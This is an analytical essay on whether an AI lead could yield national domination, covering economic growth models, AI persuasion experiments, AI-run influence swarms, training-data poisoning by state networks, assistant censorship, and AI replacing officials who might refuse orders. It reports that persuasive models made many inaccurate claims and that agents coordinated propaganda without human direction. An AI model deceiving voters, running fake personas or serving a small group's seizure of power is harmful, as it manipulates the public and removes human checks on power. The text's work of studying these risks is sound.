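Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making AI systems and defences more resilient instead of relying on winning the race. Hendrycks and Khoja object to heavy protection because it removes a rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance. Mazarr's approach makes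 sense if superintelligence arrives as gradually and unevenly as he expects. But in a sudden intelligence explosion, well-protected data centres would mainly help the leader, and its rivals would have lost their options short of war.

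## Whether a lead could grow into economic dominance

A nation that cannot safely attack its rivals might still outgrow them. If it came to produce 99 per cent of the world's goods and services, it could outspend everyone else on weapons and research. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson describes such growth as a route to a decisive strategic advantage that requires no aggression and breaks no international norms. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

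### Growth that speeds up

Countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grew by 2 per cent a year, it would still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern once robots can do physical work too. A country that builds a factory today has to find people to run it. With AI and robots, it could use its output to build more workers, which would produce the output to build still more.

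He illustrates this with a formula in which the growth rate rises with output:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger one initially grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller one at 1 per cent.

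| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The formula makes the larger economy's output infinite in year 50, so it must stop describing any real economy before then. The smaller economy takes 50 years to reach the larger one's starting point and stays exactly 50 years behind. The ratio of their outputs grows because 50 years of progress counts for more and more, just as a lead of a few months in AI would count for more during an intelligence explosion.

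Growth could have this effect long before it approached infinity. If two economies both grow at 3 per cent and one is 50 per cent larger, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If growth later sped up until output doubled every two years, those 14 years would amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as the other.

### Whether growth would speed up at all

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, and their median forecast for American growth was 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks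 faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent.

The economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and robotic factories take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These are good reasons to expect a delay but weaker reasons to expect a permanent limit, since robots that could do nearly all industrial work could presumably build power plants. The economists may also have underestimated the technology. The survey's moderate scenario for 2030 included AI completing coding tasks that take a person five days, and METR's figure of 27 hours for November 2026 is already more than three working days.

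Much of the disagreement is about whether any essential work would be left for humans. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, lists estimates that AI will raise output by between 1 and 45 per cent in total, mostly over about ten years. Those estimates assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that if machines could do every human task, output would grow by about 45 per cent a year, or roughly fortyfold in a decade.

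Two theoretical papers describe what could push an economy towards Hanson's result or hold it back. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate. Either alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output infinite within a finite time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks that an economy cannot grow without. Many of these are harder for machines than for people, and human labour stays necessary if automating them takes too much computing power. If computing power can grow without limit, however, human labour stays necessary only if no amount of computing could automate at least one of these tasks. Even plumbing, which is hard for robots, could probably be automated with enough computing power, so such bottlenecks seem more likely to postpone an acceleration than to prevent it.

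### Trade and self-sufficiency

The formula treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade, and a group that trades freely grows more like one large economy. The other countries could therefore form a bloc three times the size of the United States and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world.

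He thinks AI could give the United States economic dominance, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold around the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce nearly three-quarters of the total. The comparison is generous to his argument, since Britain's rise took centuries and still left it with less than a tenth of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half, but that would be dominance by an alliance, which can break up, rather than by one nation.

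Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for essential parts. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. Davidson replies that if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country that had over half of the total would still have over half. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms. If its output was doubling every year, the country would soon recover the loss.

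This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else 40. If the leader lost two-thirds of its output and the others lost only one-third, the leader would have 20 units and the others about 27, so the others would pull ahead. A supplier like ASML could also refuse a bad offer and wait a few months for a rival AI company to catch up.

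### How machines and factories spread

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Other countries can copy technology that the leader has to invent, which is partly how Japan and then China grew faster than the United States for decades. Physical products are especially hard to keep secret, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers, but Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, left for America in 1789 and rebuilt the machines there from memory.

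AI companies would also have strong reasons to help foreigners build things. The United States might have most of the world's best AI, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to use their existing factories to make robots. An American company that refused to sell this service would lose the customer to a competitor, perhaps a Chinese one. The robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them and where they would build the next generation of robots. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the American lead in AI is large.

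Profits from a German factory could go to Americans. If only one American company had superintelligence, it could charge monopoly prices for access, and American investors could gradually buy the factories. The company could also instruct its AI not to help foreign firms copy its designs.

Copied robots can become outdated as quickly as stolen AI models. If a firm needs a year to copy a robot and a better one comes out every three months, the copy is four generations behind when it goes on sale. The firm's own AI could speed up the copying, but only if it was not too far behind the leader's. Diffusion should therefore be effective at eroding a lead of a few months in a gradual race, but not the lead of a secretive project in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

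To block diffusion, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. The country would be poorer for a while in exchange for a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson doubts that Americans would willingly shut out other democracies to achieve this. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might also block diffusion.

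An alliance that did this would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may prefer not to start. Davidson finds this objection interesting but not decisive. A shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop a region from breaking away.

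He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to block diffusion. He does not know whether any country would make that effort. This conclusion is much narrower than the formula alone suggests. A nation that had the best AI and traded openly would become very rich, but so would many of its customers.

Davidson suggests that a leading country could keep others from catching up by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Far more energy is available there than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system and keep that share permanently. However, its rivals would see this coming, and some would have nuclear weapons they could use to resist.

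### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's formula gives the advantage to the largest economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, instead models two economies of equal income, one of which gets a head start in AI. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer catch up. The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely they use it) and hardware (how many chips and data centres they have to run it).

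A country can use AI heavily without having built it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that people in Singapore used Anthropic's AI 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, and Canadians 2.9 times as much, although neither country built it. Use was generally higher in richer countries, so the report warns that AI could reverse the recent trend of poorer countries catching up.

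In the simplest version of Sytsma's model, hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over. Two equations then describe how the gaps change each year:

change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The number a is negative if the follower catches up by copying. If a is −0.14, half the technology gap would disappear in about five years. The number a is positive if better AI helps its owner build still better AI faster than the follower can copy, as in an intelligence explosion. The number b measures how much AI improves through use, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. Sytsma always makes d negative, because followers eventually adopt the technology too.

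The gaps can widen even when a and d are both negative. This happens if

b × c > a × d

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink if the other did not feed it. If b and c are both 0.1, the gaps close, because the product of b and c (0.01) is smaller than the product of a and d (0.04). The gaps widen if b and c are both 0.3, which raises their product to 0.09. Sytsma calls this feedback a flywheel, in which using AI produces data that improves it, and better AI attracts more use.

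If hardware is scarce, a different feedback loop can drive the leader's growth. The leader spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI. This improves the AI and raises the leader's income again. The shortage then protects the leader because the follower cannot afford to build as much.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. The two economies converged in about 20 per cent of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the remaining runs, the economies diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent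 richer after 20 years.

If the leader's income were a hundred times the follower's and the leader spent a tenth of it on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of the leader's hardware spending. To open that income gap from equality in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent included a self-reinforcing technology gap (a positive value of *a*). Hardware spending drove 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel alone drove the remaining two. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

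Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented, from its weakest version to its strongest.

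| Late response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3% to 11.5% | 30% to 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.3% to 0.8% | 10% to 19% |

Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented only about a quarter of the gaps in runs with an explosion. The figures for runs without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look. A follower may also be unable to use denial. If the United States were the leader, for example, China would have few ways to restrict the US supply of advanced chips.

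### Why these shares are not probabilities

Economic dominance emerges in 39 to 62 per cent of the simulations, but Sytsma says they are not a forecast. The shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, especially the range for a. Sytsma drew a uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the technology gap reinforces itself by assumption in 62.5 per cent of draws. About 78 per cent of those runs reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Giving self-reinforcement only a 10 per cent chance, with nothing else changed, would lower the share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap from about half to about 13 per cent.

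The top of the range also looks too high. Sytsma derived it from an estimate of how much automated research would speed up software progress, and assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would persist as a gap between the two economies. This gives an extra growth rate of about 0.5 a year, which would multiply the leader's technological advantage by about 1.65 each year. But the model measures gaps as logarithms, so setting *a* to 0.5 makes the growth rate itself rise as the advantage grows. After five years, a leader that started 2.7 times ahead would be 33 times ahead if the extra growth rate stayed at 0.5, but nearly 200,000 times ahead with *a* at 0.5 and no other feedback.

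Sytsma also had no historical evidence for b and c, and drew values for both from between 0 and 1. The model assumes that AI can do all human work and reliably does what its operators want. It includes no third countries, no wars and almost no trade, and it doesn't limit how large the gap can grow. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing indefinitely. The model is more useful for showing what a lasting lead would depend on. A leader could pull away without an intelligence explosion, but in these runs it rarely got very far ahead within 20 years unless better AI also helped it improve AI faster than its rival could copy the improvements.

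### What a much richer nation could do to another society

A decisive economic advantage would give the leader a great deal of influence, though Sytsma cautions that it does not mean the leader can compel anyone by force. A nation with 100 times the income of the affected society could match that society's entire output by spending 1 per cent of its own income there. It could buy the society's largest companies, finance its political parties and hire away its best engineers. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on the leader's AI, the leader could threaten to switch it off. Over time, the leader could also turn its wealth into weapons and perhaps overcome some of the obstacles to military dominance, including nuclear deterrence.

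Economic dominance would not automatically give the leading nation control over another country. A government can ban foreign ownership, block foreign services and jail people who take foreign money, if it is willing to be poorer. Cuba's communist government has survived more than sixty years of embargo by the United States, whose economy is now more than 100 times the size of Cuba's. Soviet aid helped for the first three decades, but the government stayed in power after the Soviet Union collapsed.

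A society could also fall far behind and still be much better off than before. If its economy grew by 10 per cent a year while the leader's grew by 45 per cent, it would be nearly seven times as rich after 20 years. Its people might buy the leader's products, watch the leader's films and send their children to the leader's universities, while their own parliament still made the laws. They might change a great deal without the leader directing the change. To direct it against organised resistance, the leader would need people or machines inside the society to carry out its wishes, and a way to deal with those who refused its money.

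## Control over what people read and believe

A government that cannot conquer a society or buy its obedience might still change what its people believe. Suppose it wants the public to accept the cancellation of an election. It could have a chatbot argue the case with each voter separately, fill social media with invented people who all seem to agree, or keep most voters from learning that a court has ruled the cancellation illegal. Researchers have measured the power to persuade individuals quite precisely, but they know much less about how invented people affect public opinion. Gatekeeping, the power to decide what information reaches people, is probably the most useful of the three for domination, and it works very differently at home and abroad.

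### Persuading people one at a time

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

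The AI outperformed the human persuaders in every comparison, even though the best of them could win £1,000. The 56 competitive debaters, who included four world champions, had also chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
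| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who first opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans.

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. These models could say much more than a champion debater in the same time, but they showed no sign of making better individual arguments.

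An earlier study supports this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion could add more. It raised one small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

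Persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 study, 81 per cent of the AI's claims were mostly accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the model was told to argue with facts. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among opponents, and get nearly 30 per cent of its claims wrong. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, because instructing a model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. A government that did not care about the truth would therefore have little to gain or lose by lying in such conversations.

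Votes are harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The US sample was 2,306 people, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Americans who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot became about 2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot gained Donald Trump about 1.4 points. In Canada, the gains were 5 points for Mark Carney and 7 for Pierre Poilievre. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one point, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

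Some experiments found no persuasive advantage for conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. These studies used older models than the 2026 experiments did, but they give reason to doubt that every chatbot is more persuasive than every advertisement. A video also takes much less of a voter's time.

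The effects also fade. In the 2025 policy study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the American election experiment at about a third. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a related experiment, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

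### What these shifts would mean for a whole country

In an election with 100 million voters split evenly between two candidates, if every voter talked to a chatbot on election day and 2 per cent of them switched to the candidate it promoted, that candidate would win by 52 per cent to 48. If only a tenth of voters talked to it, the result would be 50.2 to 49.8. If that tenth talked to it a month earlier and two-thirds of the effect faded, the candidate would still win by about 133,000 votes, more than John F. Kennedy's lead of roughly 113,000 in the American popular vote of 1960.

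Chatbots could decide a close election, which would be serious. But nearly half the voters would still have chosen the losing side, and that side could use chatbots too.

The extreme scenario requires much more, because most adults' beliefs about public affairs must change and stay changed for at least thirty years. If a single conversation raised average support for a policy from 40 to 53, support would drift back to about 42 within a year, so the government would have to repeat the conversation. Suppose each conversation adds 13 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect remains after a month. With one conversation a month, support would eventually cycle between 9 points above its starting level just before each conversation and 22 points above it just after.

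That would be a large and lasting change, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up in this way. People who already agree can't shift as far, and some would get bored or annoyed. Covering 30 issues a month at 14 minutes each would take each person seven hours, and the participants in these experiments were paid for their time.

The experiments reveal little about values, because they measured voting intentions, small gifts to charity and agreement with particular policies. Someone who comes to support higher defence spending after reading twenty claims about Russian missiles may care about the same things as before and have a new view of how to protect them. The success of factual arguments fits this explanation. Even forty years of communist rule in East Germany changed the views of perhaps only one person in six on the role of the state.

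### Filling public discussion with artificial voices

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. This is often sensible, because a hundred people who reach the same conclusion independently are better evidence than one. But a hundred accounts run by one operator are no better evidence than a single account.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more capable operation, in which AI could run many accounts with little human supervision. The accounts in such a swarm would keep lasting identities, remember past exchanges, pursue a common goal in different words, and adjust to how people respond. Older bots were fairly easy to detect because they often posted near-identical messages at the same time. A swarm could spend months discussing football or childcare in a local group before any of its accounts mentioned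 politics.

Past operations were much less effective. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and their colleagues cite this result but note that the operators relied on human labour and also aimed to spread distrust.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that, as of October 2026, there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They expect mixed teams first, in which people supply local knowledge and strategy while AI writes, translates and keeps the fake personas consistent. One state-backed campaign already produced more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

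Other evidence mostly shows that fake activity is easy to produce. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), researchers bought fake engagement on social media. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts on seven platforms delivered over 100,000 interactions, with limited detection. But purchased likes are not evidence that any real person changed their mind. Clemson University's *Digital Yard Signs* examined a network of AI-run accounts that replied to real users' posts about subjects such as voter identification. The replies got some views because they appeared in other people's conversations, but they attracted few likes or reposts.

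Influence operations also have to compete with other AI-generated material online. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X have responded by behaving more like people instead of posting more. Some operations try to appear authoritative. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes one that promoted a supposed expert community whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work.

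View counts are an unreliable measure of influence. Before the November 2026 US midterms, Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of AI-made clips that appeared to show film stars attacking Democrats, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Inflated counts can make a clip look popular to real users, but they can also make a failed campaign look successful to journalists and perhaps to the officials who paid for it.

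Simulations suggest that coordinating AI agents will not be a major obstacle to running a propaganda campaign. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), researchers simulated an influence operation and varied how much information the AI agents had about it. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) concludes that such agents can organise a campaign without human direction, and warns that they could make fringe views look mainstream. The agents did coordinate in the simulation, but their effect on real voters is a projection.

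Schroeder, Cha and their colleagues project that swarms could harass journalists and dissidents until they left public life. Swarms could also spread doubts about courts and electoral commissions until people accepted "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election. These dangers are plausible, and a government trying to stay in power might need nothing more, because confused and frightened people find it hard to organise.

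But the result would be distrust rather than obedience, as Fearon expects of subversion in general. Someone who suspects that half the accounts online are fake has less reason to trust either the old authorities or the new one. Fake accounts therefore look more useful for weakening a foreign society than for governing it.

### Deciding what reaches people at all

A government that can keep a massacre or a court ruling out of the news does not have to explain it or win an argument about it. Newspaper editors and search engines have long had some of this power over what people learn, but AI assistants could concentrate it. A search page offers ten links that may disagree, while an assistant usually gives one answer that leaves some information out.

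Whoever controls the assistant can remove documents from its training data or add others, train it to refuse certain questions, give it standing instructions that users do not see, and limit which websites it searches. A government can also block competing assistants, which makes the other measures much more effective.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI assistants every week, some of them about politics, as Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues note. But when the Reuters Institute surveyed 48 countries and territories for its *Digital News Report 2025*, only 7 per cent of respondents got news from a chatbot each week, though 15 per cent of those under 25 did. The share has probably grown since, and search engines now show AI answers to people who didn't ask for them.

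Assistants still cannot reach everybody. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that radio was the most widely used source of news in a recent survey of 38 African countries. But they warn that internet users there include many of the journalists, teachers and religious leaders who pass news on to everyone else, so a false story can travel from a phone to a radio programme and lose any clues to its origin.

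Outsiders can influence an assistant without controlling it. On 20 October 2026, a fake and probably AI-generated video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, and researchers traced it to a Russia-linked group. The next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked about it. So did Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that did not mention it. The systems were vulnerable because hardly anyone had yet published a reliable account. This weakness matters most in the last days before an election, but it usually shrinks as reporters cover the story.

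Some influence operations may target AI systems directly. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. It seems to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training AI. It is less clear whether the Talarico video was meant for chatbots or reached them by accident.

A government that dominates its own media can have a similar effect without trickery, by publishing a great deal. The sociologist Hannah Waight and her colleagues found Chinese state media in the web text that developers use to train models. Further training on such material made a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and commercial models described that government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. This is good evidence that state media can influence AI made in other countries,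 but it does not show how much the answers change readers' opinions.

Direct control has more obvious effects. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and when they did answer, their replies were shorter and less accurate. Users can tell that something is missing when a model refuses, but they may not notice when a smooth answer leaves out the important part, so a more capable censor might refuse less often.

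Chinese companies publish the weights of many of these models, so a school in Kenya or a bank in Brazil could build a service on one, and that service could leave out the same information. But the companies also give up control when they publish the weights, because others can retrain the models. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result for anyone to use.

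### What happened when Beijing students got past the censors

The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether people would use uncensored information if they could get it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they followed about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing for 18 months from late 2015, and gave some of the students a free tool to bypass China's internet censorship. Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students given the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

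Other students received the tool and, for about four months, could earn small rewards by answering quiz questions based on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Many of them kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended, and some later paid for access themselves. These students became better informed about events the government had censored, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about China's economy. They were also more likely to say they planned to leave the country.

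The experiment suggests that censorship can work with very little force, since most students did not look for the information they were missing. That information could still persuade them, however, and those who read it for a few months changed their minds. These students passed little of the news on to others, which helps explain why a censor can tolerate a few well-informed people.

An AI assistant could strengthen this kind of censorship by giving students a friendly, plausible explanation when they ask about a forbidden event. They may then stop looking, whereas a search that found nothing might have made them curious. But an uncensored assistant could do what the quizzes did by bringing up foreign news in ordinary conversation. To prevent this, the government would have to block every such assistant, including ones people can download and run on a laptop.

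The participants were students at universities in Beijing, and probably found it easier than most Chinese people to follow foreign news. The experiment also took place when the economy was growing by nearly 7 per cent a year. People might look for other sources much sooner if prices doubled or their sons died in a war, because the official account would then conflict with what they saw for themselves.

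### From influence to domination

Most people pay little attention to politics, which limits persuasion by any method. They skip advertisements, and few would choose to debate pension reform at length with an AI. An assistant they already use for homework, medical questions and tax forms can reach them more easily because it can mention politics in passing. Nobody has measured how years of such remarks would affect people's beliefs.

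The fading of persuasion's effects would matter less to a government that could repeat its message every day. The effects of China's new politics textbooks lasted after students left school, perhaps because they had studied the same ideas in class for a long time and had to learn them for exams. Such prolonged teaching is much closer to what a state can do than a single conversation is.

A superintelligence might persuade far better than the models in these experiments. It could know a person for ten years, give them good advice about their health and money, and wait for the right moment to ask for their trust. It might work out which 5,000 officials, editors and officers mattered most and concentrate on persuading them. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they tested few-minute conversations between strangers.

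However, if the gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute continued, a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would be only about 5 points more persuasive. Among the commercial models, whose makers trained them in different ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can move a person's opinion in a short conversation. A superintelligence could discover something that breaks this trend, but the trend itself doesn't point to near-total control of people's minds.

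It also suggests that a lead in AI gives only a small lead in persuasion. If the leading nation's model used ten times as much training compute as its rival's, its advantage would be about 1.6 points. Two competing campaigns would then largely cancel each other out, much as rival parties' advertising does today. To get the full benefit, a government would have to silence its rivals, and the police and telecommunications law would help it do that more than a slightly better chatbot would.

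The phrase "AI monopoly" can hide the difference between having the only superintelligence and having a monopoly over information. A nation could have the only superintelligence while people everywhere still heard from opposition parties, priests, neighbours and older AI models. People can learn from these sources that a famine is real, even if none of them is as clever as the superintelligence. Only a monopoly over information removes them, and a government is much more likely to have that at home than abroad.

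At home, a government can license broadcasters, choose textbooks, require AI assistants to follow official guidance, and block foreign ones. Its officials speak the language, and many people already regard it as legitimate. It can also punish anyone who spreads a different account. A superintelligence could make this control easier by reading every post and answering every question, although it might still fail where people could see that the official account was false.

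The same government starts with almost none of these powers abroad. Another society can ban the government's AI assistants, as China has kept out ChatGPT, or develop its own from open-weight models. People may also discount what a foreign system tells them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an American experiment in which people were harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was politically biased. Labelling a message as written by AI has not made people harder to persuade, so they seem to care more about which side a system favours than about whether it is an AI.

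Foreign governments disguise their role in influencing what people read. Russia used a false persona to place articles in American publications in 2016, recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020, and secretly paid popular commentators in 2024. AI makes such disguises cheaper, and a superintelligence might make them nearly impossible to detect. But a government that has to stay hidden cannot close newspapers, change the curriculum or order every phone company to install its AI assistant.

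A foreign government could gain much more power over a country that depended on its AI. If most schools, newsrooms and ministries used one foreign company's assistant, and that company's government could secretly change the answers, it would have some of a domestic censor's power without occupying the country. The country could still switch suppliers if it noticed in time and another was available. To prevent this, the foreign government would need control over the regulators who approve the software, the officials who buy it and the police who deal with people using something else.

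## Control over institutions, and whether it could be permanent

Regulators, police officers and other officials can refuse a ruler's orders or carry them out badly on purpose. Every government has needed enough of them to cooperate, because no ruler can collect taxes, guard prisons and read mail alone. AI that could do these jobs would weaken one of the oldest limits on political power.

### Why rulers have needed so many people

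In August 1991, the head of the KGB, the Soviet defence minister and several other senior officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They formally commanded nearly every armed man in the country, but when they wanted a KGB special unit to storm the Russian parliament building, its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Refusing an order does not always stop it, because a ruler can replace one general, though not most of them at once. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Communist Party replaced him, his soldiers went in without him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

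A plot that needs fewer people is also more likely to stay secret. If each participant has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 60 per cent chance.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* applies this reasoning to AI. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. The leaders of such undertakings have to convince their workers that the work is at least acceptable, but a small group with a large AI workforce would not have to. The group might also depend less on the public for taxes. Even a selfish government has some reason to look after its people, because healthy, contented people work harder and pay more tax. That reason would weaken if a few AI companies provided most of the government's revenue. Oil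 revenue has had this effect in several monarchies, though Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

AI workers could refuse orders too, if their developers trained them to. But a thousand copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey, whereas a thousand officials each decide for themselves. Whoever trains the model would therefore hold power that thousands of people now share.

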